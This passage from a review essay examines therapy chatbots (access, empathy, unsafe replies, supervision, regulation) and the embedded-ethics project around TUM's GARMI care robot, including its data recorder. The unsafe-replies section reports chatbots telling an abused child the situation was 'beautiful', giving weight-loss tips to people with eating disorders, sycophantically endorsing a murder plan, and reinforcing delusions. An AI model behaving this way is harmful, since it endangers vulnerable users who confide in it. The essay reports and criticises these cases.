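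Some users' accounts support the argument about access. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, a 2024 study, people described using generative chatbots, which compose new replies instead of choosing from prepared ones. A 28-year-old in China said that therapy there was scarce or too expensive. A chatbot called Pi helped a 60-year-old American start seeing a therapist, and he also used it to prepare for sessions. His case counts against the fear that chatbots will keep people away from professionals, but the study cannot show whether chatbots more often lead people to therapy or away from it. Many participants also found that the chatbots did not match human empathy.

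Professionals judge the quality of AI differently depending on the task. Jurblum and Selzer mention a study in which health professionals rated an AI's answers to patients' questions as better and more empathetic than physicians' answers. But in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, published in April 2025, participants who tried Replika and Wysa called the care "superficial" and "generic". One found Wysa's advice on controlling emotions too instructional and not validating.

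*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (May 2025) offers a likely explanation. General-purpose assistants are built to supply information and solutions, while a therapist often does better to ask questions that help patients find their own answers. A good answer to a single medical question is therefore weak evidence that a program can conduct therapy. The study concludes that ordinary chatbots are no substitute for psychotherapy, but that they could be useful between sessions for brief exchanges that a therapist plans and supervises. This is a form of the blended care that Fiske and colleagues favoured.

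### Unsafe replies

The malfunctions that Fiske and colleagues described in 2019 were breakdowns, but later authors have paid more attention to chatbots that give harmful replies while working normally. The best-known case predates the paper. Vilaza and McCashin recount that in December 2018 the BBC showed Woebot's reply to a message purportedly from a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot said it was sorry and that the message showed how much the child cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful".

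A failure like this can do harm beyond the conversation. Vilaza and McCashin point out that people who have had a bad experience with a chatbot may become less willing to seek help in person. That would be especially serious for a child who has just disclosed abuse for the first time. In another failure, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot Tessa gave weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders, and the association took it offline.

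Generative chatbots can respond to a much wider range of messages than the Woebot of 2018, but they have a different weakness. Jurblum and Selzer describe "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to distort facts to give users the answer they seem to want. They mention a Replika chatbot that encouraged a user's plan to murder the Queen of England, and suggest that it may have endorsed the plan because it was meant to be helpful. In therapy, agreeing with the patient can be the wrong response, for instance when the patient believes that the neighbours are poisoning him.

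Clinicians have begun to report such cases. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, from September 2026, cites case reports in which conversational AI reinforced delusions or contributed to unsafe health decisions. It adds that general-purpose models respond inconsistently to suicidal crises and sometimes depart from established principles of suicide prevention. Case reports do not show how often these harms occur, and the article calls the evidence preliminary.

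Developers could reduce the risk by restricting what users can type, but Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues note that the program then responds less well to what a person wants to say. Woebot's prepared buttons kept conversations on track but left little room for an unusual problem. Probably no level of restriction avoids both difficulties, which is a reason to require tests with crisis messages before release. Such tests would also make the fourth recommendation's demand for "reliable pathways of risk-assessment" more concrete.

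Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues raise a fair objection to much of this literature. Human therapists also cause harm, sometimes because they are short of time, and the same harm is not obviously worse when a machine causes it. The comparison should include human mistakes, but the scale differs, because a fault in a popular program can affect many users before anyone corrects it.

### Supervision and professional guidance

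Most writers who discuss supervision want a clinician involved. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found that a common recommendation in the literature they surveyed is to use conversational AI only in addition to human care. Knox and colleagues object that this would exclude people who have no therapist. They propose a prescription system in which a new user talks to a human therapist, perhaps by video, and gives informed consent before using the chatbot.

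This would partly help the woman whose district has no mental health services. She would need to consult a therapist only once, from anywhere with an internet connection, and the therapist could turn away patients for whom a chatbot is too risky. But suicidal thoughts may first appear months after the consultation, and she would then still need someone to contact. According to work by Denecke and colleagues cited in the review, some commercial chatbots offer immediate support from professionals, but usually for a fee. Many of the people with the least access to care could not pay it.

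Supervision can also be hard on therapists. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon warn that a therapist who receives alarms from a chatbot may in effect be on duty day and night, which could harm her own health and the care she gives. Some patients confide in a program because no human is listening, and they may see a sudden call from a clinician as a breach of privacy. A provider could address the privacy concern by explaining at the start when it will alert someone. Keeping therapists from being constantly on call requires enough staff to share the work.

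Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cite a 2016 proposal by Luxton and co-authors that coaching or symptom assessment may need a different level of supervision from treatment. This is more practical than a single rule for everything from a breathing exercise to the treatment of severe depression, although a user can move from one to the other in a single evening.

The 2019 paper's second recommendation was that professional associations provide guidelines and help prepare young doctors. In 2024 Jurblum and Selzer were still urging the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists to set up a committee on AI that could advise the government. In February 2025 Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found no ethical guidelines specific to conversational AI in mental health care.

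The AWARE framework of 2026 helps clinicians assess a patient's use of AI. Its name stands for the topics to cover: AI use, why the patient uses it, attachment, reality and risk, and the effect on functioning. A young doctor could use it at the next appointment. It is also more relevant than advice about which product to prescribe, since many patients will have chosen a chatbot without asking anyone. One participant in the 2024 study of users said their therapist was a little afraid of the technology, and a therapist who feels that way may avoid the subject.

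### Regulation

Fiske and colleagues asked whether therapy chatbots should undergo the same assessment as other medical devices. In the United States, the answer has depended heavily on how a company describes its product. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon explained in 2023 that most medical apps could reach users without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Companies also presented many mental health apps as wellness products, which kept them further from medical regulation.

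Woebot's company stated on its website that the FDA had not evaluated or approved the product and that it should not replace clinical care. But it also wrote there that providers needed to eliminate waiting lists and that Woebot could give this kind of support. A person who can't get an appointment would understandably read this as an offer of treatment. The guidance called for in the first recommendation would have to cover what a company leads users to expect as well as its formal disclaimer.

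Privacy law had a similar gap. The main US law on health privacy, HIPAA, applies to healthcare organisations and the businesses that handle data for them. An app that works with neither may fall outside the law, even if the company advertises that it is "HIPAA-compliant". A user might tell a chatbot the same things she would tell a psychotherapist but have much weaker legal protection. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon want providers to tell users this clearly, which would be a useful addition to the fifth recommendation's guidance on consent.

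In 2024, Jurblum and Selzer suggested that Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, should consider treating AI therapists as medical devices. They also wanted clinicians trained in psychotherapy to help develop and oversee these systems, which they expect to need continued monitoring after approval and release.

The sixth recommendation, that experts should examine the algorithms, has become harder to carry out. An inspector could in principle read the early Woebot's decision tree and find the reply a distressed child would receive. A generative model has no fixed list of replies to inspect, and Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon note that even developers may be unable to explain how a complex system produced its answer. Inspectors would have to rely more on testing what the system does, and repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model.

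Rules for medical devices would also not cover some of the programs that people use most like therapists. Jurblum and Selzer call ChatGPT and Character AI "off-label pseudo-therapists", borrowing the term for drugs prescribed for a purpose the regulator has not approved. A doctor is responsible for the decision to prescribe a drug off-label, but people usually decide on their own to use a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist, and the company can say that it never offered therapy.

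## The GARMI care robot: ethics and social science inside a robotics team

*An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2020) first proposed placing ethicists in a development team from the start. *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for medical AI. The Responsible Robotics project tried the approach on GARMI.

### Why principles were not enough

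McLennan and colleagues cite a review that found 84 documents with principles or guidelines for AI, many of them similar to the four principles the 2019 paper used to judge robot therapists. But knowing that a robot should respect autonomy isn't enough for an engineer to decide how often GARMI should remind a woman to do exercises she has already refused.

Doctors can work with such general principles because medicine has supports that AI development lacks. Following Brent Mittelstadt, McLennan and colleagues list four: common aims and duties towards the people it serves, a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong mechanisms of accountability. Few engineers have systematic training in ethics, and a course or two would not make them experts. McLennan and colleagues still keep the principles as a starting point. They expect them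 to work better in medical AI than elsewhere because an ethicist can bring medicine's aims and values into the team.

The other difficulty is that ethics committees often see an application only when it reaches clinical trials, after the engineers have finished much of the design. In her 2020 interview with the Technical University of Munich, Alena Buyx gave an example from Garmisch-Partenkirchen, where the robotics researchers were planning model apartments for older people and robots to share. An open layout with few doors would give the robots room to move. At a joint meeting, the team noted that older people are used to private rooms and might find such an apartment upsetting, which the engineers had not explicitly considered. Everyone there presumably valued privacy already, but someone had to point out, while the apartments were still being planned, that the layout would affect it.

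### How an ethicist joins a team, and who decides

Ideally, the ethicist is a dedicated member of the team. McLennan and colleagues point to Jeantine Lunshof, who for years attended lab meetings at Harvard's Wyss Institute, co-wrote papers and helped draft research protocols. A team that can't afford this could have an ethicist from elsewhere join its development meetings regularly. Calling one in only when a problem appears is not enough, because the engineers may not recognise it.

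The ethicist needs training in ethical analysis and a basic understanding of machine learning, robot design and the clinical field. She should say which ethical theory she is using and why it suits the project. Where confidentiality allows, the team should report the issues it found, its reasoning and any remaining disagreements.

McLennan and colleagues leave open who decides when an ethicist and an engineer disagree. The lead developer could keep the final say, much as a doctor remains responsible for treatment after consulting a hospital ethicist, or the team could share decisions more evenly. The researchers ask each team to settle this at the start and to develop a procedure for disagreements, but they don't describe one. This is a serious gap, because an ethicist with no vote can only try to persuade. They acknowledge that an ethicist in a company may face "extreme power differentials",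 and mention the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

Embedded ethics resembles responsible research and innovation (RRI), an older framework that also considers a technology's wider effects early and involves the people it will affect. According to McLennan and colleagues, RRI mostly concerns policy and the governance of innovation. Embedded ethicists work beside developers without trying to govern them, because they believe an open conversation requires this. Some definitions of RRI also include making new products acceptable and marketable. McLennan and colleagues want to keep ethics separate from that aim, and they think ethicists should not assume that technology is the best answer to a social need.

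### The project and its hosts

The team planned to study two technologies, GARMI and a smart arm prosthesis, according to *Responsible Robotics (RR-AI)*, the project page of the team's funder, the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt). The specific results on the page all concern robots in elderly care, so the prosthesis seems to have played a much smaller part.

Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the work in *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice*. The paper reflects on their own experience in the project as social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and roboticists. They date the project from 2020 to 2024, whereas bidt lists it as completed on 30 June 2023. The dates probably differ because the team continued a joint study of GARMI after the funding ended.

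Their host was the Geriatronics Initiative, launched in 2018 by TUM's robotics institute (formerly the school MSRM, now the Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence, or MIRMI). The initiative's 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, under six principal investigators, were developing GARMI as a research platform for emergency assistance, diagnostics, telemedicine and rehabilitation. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a trial audit of GARMI's vision software, describes a rehabilitation exercise during which the robot's cameras film the patient's face. If the software classifies the expression as pain, GARMI stops the exercise and goes into standby.

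The bidt grant gave separate and equal shares to the participating chairs in science and technology studies (STS), medical ethics, robotics and law, so the social scientists and ethicists did not depend on the roboticists for money. Two roboticists from the initiative, paid by the grant, were also full members of Responsible Robotics and acted as go-betweens.

Under the proposal, ethicists were supposed to be involved from the first day, but Responsible Robotics joined two years after the initiative began, when the engineers were working on their first prototype of GARMI. Breuer and colleagues consider this early enough to influence the design, and having a real machine to discuss was useful. However, the initiative had already chosen a humanoid robot as its flagship, so the new members arrived too late to ask whether older people needed one.

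The members of Responsible Robotics met every week, and the entire team met every quarter. They also did smaller activities together. At automatica, a trade fair in Munich in 2022, they shared the only booth about social and ethical questions and asked companies what they did about ethics. Company representatives recognised the term to some extent but seemed to make little use of it. The team also taught a four-day course for 20 students in Garmisch-Partenkirchen. Breuer and colleagues concede that these smaller activities did not change anyone's research much, but say they built the trust that later work relied on.

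### Engineers, nurses and the public

The social scientists studied the engineers before trying to change anything. For *How Engineers' Imaginaries of Healthcare Shape Design and User Engagement*, Breuer, Braun and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 engineers and observed their work to learn how they pictured hospitals, nurses and nursing. This matters because people who have never worked in nursing have to design from what they imagine it to be. The engineers tended to speak of "assistance" systems, a modest-sounding term that leaves open which parts of nursing a machine would take over and which parts people would come to value less.

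Some engineers consulted healthcare experts or interned in nursing homes, but most of the initiative's contact with care workers aimed to win their acceptance. Breuer and colleagues report that at meetings with a local care provider and at a nursing school, the roboticists showed videos of their research, assured people that they had nothing to fear from the robot, and let them operate a robot arm in a simulated remote examination. The roboticists also asked for feedback, but the exercises mainly addressed fears they assumed the care workers had.

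The social scientists and ethicists objected that the engineers would learn little this way. A nurse at such a meeting can say whether the arm frightens her, but has little chance to say that the examination is at the wrong time of day or that the patient would need someone to hold his hand. The engineers' assumption about fear may also have been wrong. In TUM's *Robotics in nursing care* (2024), Breuer says nursing is much less averse to technology than people sometimes think. Nursing students saw robots as a chance to hand over burdensome paperwork. Nursing researchers were more critical and asked whether robots would really improve patients' lives. In an interview published by MIRMI, a doctoral researcher on the project adds that they wanted a fair test, comparing care with robots to what nurses can achieve under optimal conditions rather than on an understaffed ward, where almost any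 robot would look useful.

To bring the two professions together, the STS researchers invited three roboticists and three nursing experts to a LEGO workshop led by Stevienna de Saille. The participants built models of a care robot and explained what they had intended. Using bricks meant that a nurse could build a model without knowing any engineering. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) report in *Embedded Ethics in Practice* that the group eventually agreed on a framework for responsible robotics research, which included early attention to ethical and social questions, design centred on care, and the values of compassion, autonomy and transparency.

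According to Willem and colleagues, this framework then guided the project's ongoing work. Breuer and colleagues say more cautiously that such modest efforts "planted seeds" for greater openness among the roboticists. The cautious account is easier to believe because the workshop had six participants and engineers were unlikely to vote against a value like compassion.

The team then organised focus groups in which care workers and members of the public discussed scenarios based on the initiative's current research. The scenarios gradually became more demanding, so that the researchers could see where people began to object. This worked fairly well with healthcare professionals. Nursing students, for example, suggested ways of setting up the technology that the researchers had not thought of. Members of the public often talked instead about superintelligence, or about robots that replace nurses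 entirely. The roboticists had hoped for advice on GARMI's design, and they seemed to regard this as a larger setback than the STS researchers did. The STS researchers found it interesting that media stories about AI influenced people so strongly.

Breuer and colleagues describe both superintelligence and the replacement of nurses as outside the scope of their study. That is reasonable for superintelligence, which has little to do with a robot that helps with arm exercises. The replacement of nurses is more relevant. Ruth Müller states in the TUM press release that robots should support nursing staff and not replace them, but the managers of a care home could buy a robot like GARMI and then leave a nurse's post vacant, whatever its developers intended. The 2019 paper warned of this in its third recommendation. The public arguably understood this risk well, even if their comments were of little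 use for the next prototype.

### The data recorder

The project's most concrete result is a data recorder for GARMI, which began with a question about responsibility. The ethicists had been working on the philosophical concept, but the lawyers raised a more immediate problem. If GARMI injured someone, an investigator would have to reconstruct what had happened before anyone could be held to account, so the roboticists proposed a recorder. The social scientists concluded from the focus groups that nurses and patients should be able to understand the recording too, so that they would not have to rely on an engineer's account.

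The bidt page lists four ethical and legal principles behind the design:

- Data minimisation: the robot collects only the data necessary for the purpose.
- Data security: the system protects users' sensitive data.
- Transparency: the record gives an accurate account of the robot's behaviour.
- Data visualisation: the system displays the data so that users can decide for themselves how to use it.

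In *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics*, Skerlj, Braun and colleagues (2023) derived four technical requirements from the interviews, fieldwork and legal analysis and implemented them in a tool. They say the tool helps meet the requirements they examined in the EU's Medical Device Regulation and General Data Protection Regulation.

According to bidt, the recorder uses encryption, hashing and signing. Suppose an old man's shoulder is injured while GARMI guides his arm through an exercise. Encryption ensures that only someone with the right key can read the recorded data. Hashing computes a short string from the data, called a fingerprint, which will no longer match if someone later lowers one of the recorded forces. That person could also replace the fingerprint, so it needs to be signed. In the usual arrangement, the recorder signs it with a secret key, and an investigator can use the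 matching public key to check that the data have not changed since the holder of the secret key signed them.

These techniques can't show that the data were correct when recorded, since the recorder will sign false values from a faulty sensor. They also offer little protection against whoever controls the secret key. A manufacturer that controls the key could alter the record and sign it again, so an independent body would need some control over the key.

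The idea of a recorder was not new. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes a proposal from about five years earlier to equip every robot with something like an aircraft's flight recorder. The Munich team avoided the term "black box" because it suggests something nobody can see into. Their contribution was mainly the display, which replays the encounter in a virtual environment and shows, for example, all the forces that occurred. The old man's daughter could see where the arm pushed too hard, although she might still need help to judge whether the force was unusual.

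Two of the principles conflict. In the TUM press release, team member Maximilian Braun says that the team records all interactions with the robot to understand what happened in an accident. An investigator can't know beforehand which data will matter, so this purpose is a reason to store far more than data minimisation favours. Deleting records of uneventful sessions after a fixed time would ease the conflict, though an injury that develops slowly might be noticed only after the records are gone. The replay is anonymised, but that will do little to hide someone's identity when only one person lives in the apartment.

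### What the approach achieved

The recorder would not have taken this form without the lawyers and social scientists, which is good evidence that embedded researchers can influence a design. But the recorder matters most after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't make GARMI gentler or better at recognising pain. Breuer and colleagues say the focus groups also informed other design considerations, though the recorder is the only change to the robot they describe in detail.

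The roboticists and lawyers on the project also learned how to run focus groups, and Breuer and colleagues think this made them more open to other people's concerns. The effect was strongest among the roboticists who belonged to Responsible Robotics. Breuer and colleagues rightly call this "tentative evidence", because those roboticists also spent the most time on the project and were paid from its grant.

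Social scientists in other laboratories had found it hard to criticise their hosts. Some avoided raising problems openly for fear of harming their own research, and others ended up producing whatever the laboratory needed for its grants. In Munich, by contrast, the social scientists and ethicists criticised the acceptance meetings in print in 2023, and Sami Haddadin, the head of the robotics institute, co-authored the 2024 paper that repeated the criticism. Separate funding must have made it easier to criticise the project openly.

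The criticism, however, was limited to how the engineers consulted people, and Breuer and colleagues write that their joint study stayed within the initiative's own framing of the problem. McLennan and colleagues had wanted ethicists who do not assume that technology is the best solution, but it is difficult to keep asking whether it is for four years in a team whose purpose is to build a robot. Lack of time gave the doctoral researchers another reason to hold back. As their theses advanced, they found the joint work harder to fit in, because universities do little to reward it.

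Hannah Bleher and Matthias Braun, ethicists at the University of Bonn who were not part of the project, argue in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023) that the approach depends too heavily on the individual ethicist. (Matthias Braun is not the Maximilian Braun of the Munich team.) The ethicist may adopt the team's outlook, use her position to steer the discussion, or be ignored. Without agreed criteria, two ethicists could judge similar cases differently and each give reasons. Bleher and Braun want principles, and theories that justify them, to play a larger part.

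The 2022 guidance partly answers this, since an ethicist who has to state and defend her theory is easier to challenge. But it doesn't help a team choose between two well-defended judgments. Principles would not always settle that choice either, as the conflict between minimising data and recording accidents shows. The stronger objection is that nobody has said how to judge whether embedded ethicists have done a good job. Bleher and Braun point out that the 2020 proposal itself raised this question.

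The same uncertainty makes it hard to answer the charge of "ethics washing", which means using ethicists to make a product look responsible without changing it. When the Technical University of Munich asked Buyx how to avoid this, she said they could not be certain of avoiding it. It takes openness and a willingness to act on what ethicists find, she said, and AI will also need laws, codes of conduct and possibly state incentives. McLennan and colleagues add that certificates or regulation may sometimes have to enforce the approach, and insist that it must not become a new form of industry self-regulation. Responsible Robotics can't show whether these safeguards would be enough, because its ethicists had their own funding, a sympathetic host and no product launch to delay, and a company's ethicist may have none of these advantages.

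Nobody has yet compared the results with those of a similar team without ethicists. Daniel Tigard and colleagues from the project suggest that embedded ethics may benefit developers as well as users, but say that confirming this would take substantial long-term studies, according to a summary of their article by the Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine (*New co-authored paper*, 2024). A simpler start would be to log each concern an ethicist raises and what the team does about it. After a few projects, researchers could at least see how often engineers change a design in response and how often they only discuss the concern.

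### The toolbox, and GARMI since 2024

By December 2024 the Munich researchers had used the approach, now called "embedded ethics and social science", in seven health projects. Willem and colleagues describe nine methods from this work, including literature reviews, laboratory observation, interviews between colleagues, focus groups and bias analyses.

Some results from the other projects are easier to check than those from GARMI. In a project on medical imaging, the team tested software for finding anomalies in chest X-rays. The gap in performance between men and women was larger among old patients than among young ones, and old women were at a particular disadvantage. Checking for age and sex separately could have missed this. In a project on brain implants, observing researchers and patients showed that trials needed exit plans, because it was unclear who would maintain an implant after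 a trial ended.

The approach is expensive because Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time position for the whole project. They accept that many teams, especially in poorer countries, can't afford this, and advise them to embed someone only for selected phases. They also report that engineers often expect the embedded researcher to act as an ethics board and judge their research, which suggests that some engineers still see ethics as a matter of getting permission. Clearly describing her tasks at the start helps to prevent this expectation.

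Breuer and Müller have since compared German policy documents with what engineers and nurses say, in *Toward caring imaginaries in healthcare robotics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference. Politicians and engineers largely agree that "assistive" robots will bring efficiency and relieve care workers. Nurses, when asked about robots, talk about their workload, their professional autonomy and their relationships with patients. Breuer and Müller find that these views remain "largely excluded" from decisions. This is sobering after a project that set out to include nurses, but the finding concerns German care robotics as a whole, which one team in Munich could hardly have changed much.

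GARMI was still a research product under development in 2024, according to *Pragmatic auditing*. TUM continues to invest in similar robots. In October 2026 it opened a "RoboGym", where around 100 humanoid and service robots will initially learn skills in 48 training cells (TUM, 2026). Two months earlier, ntv's *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026) used a picture of GARMI to illustrate an interview with Alexander König, a robotics professor at TUM who does not expect the big breakthrough for humanoid robots before 2036. The headline quotes a prediction that the choice may one day be between a robot and no care at all. The focus groups had wanted to discuss a similar concern.
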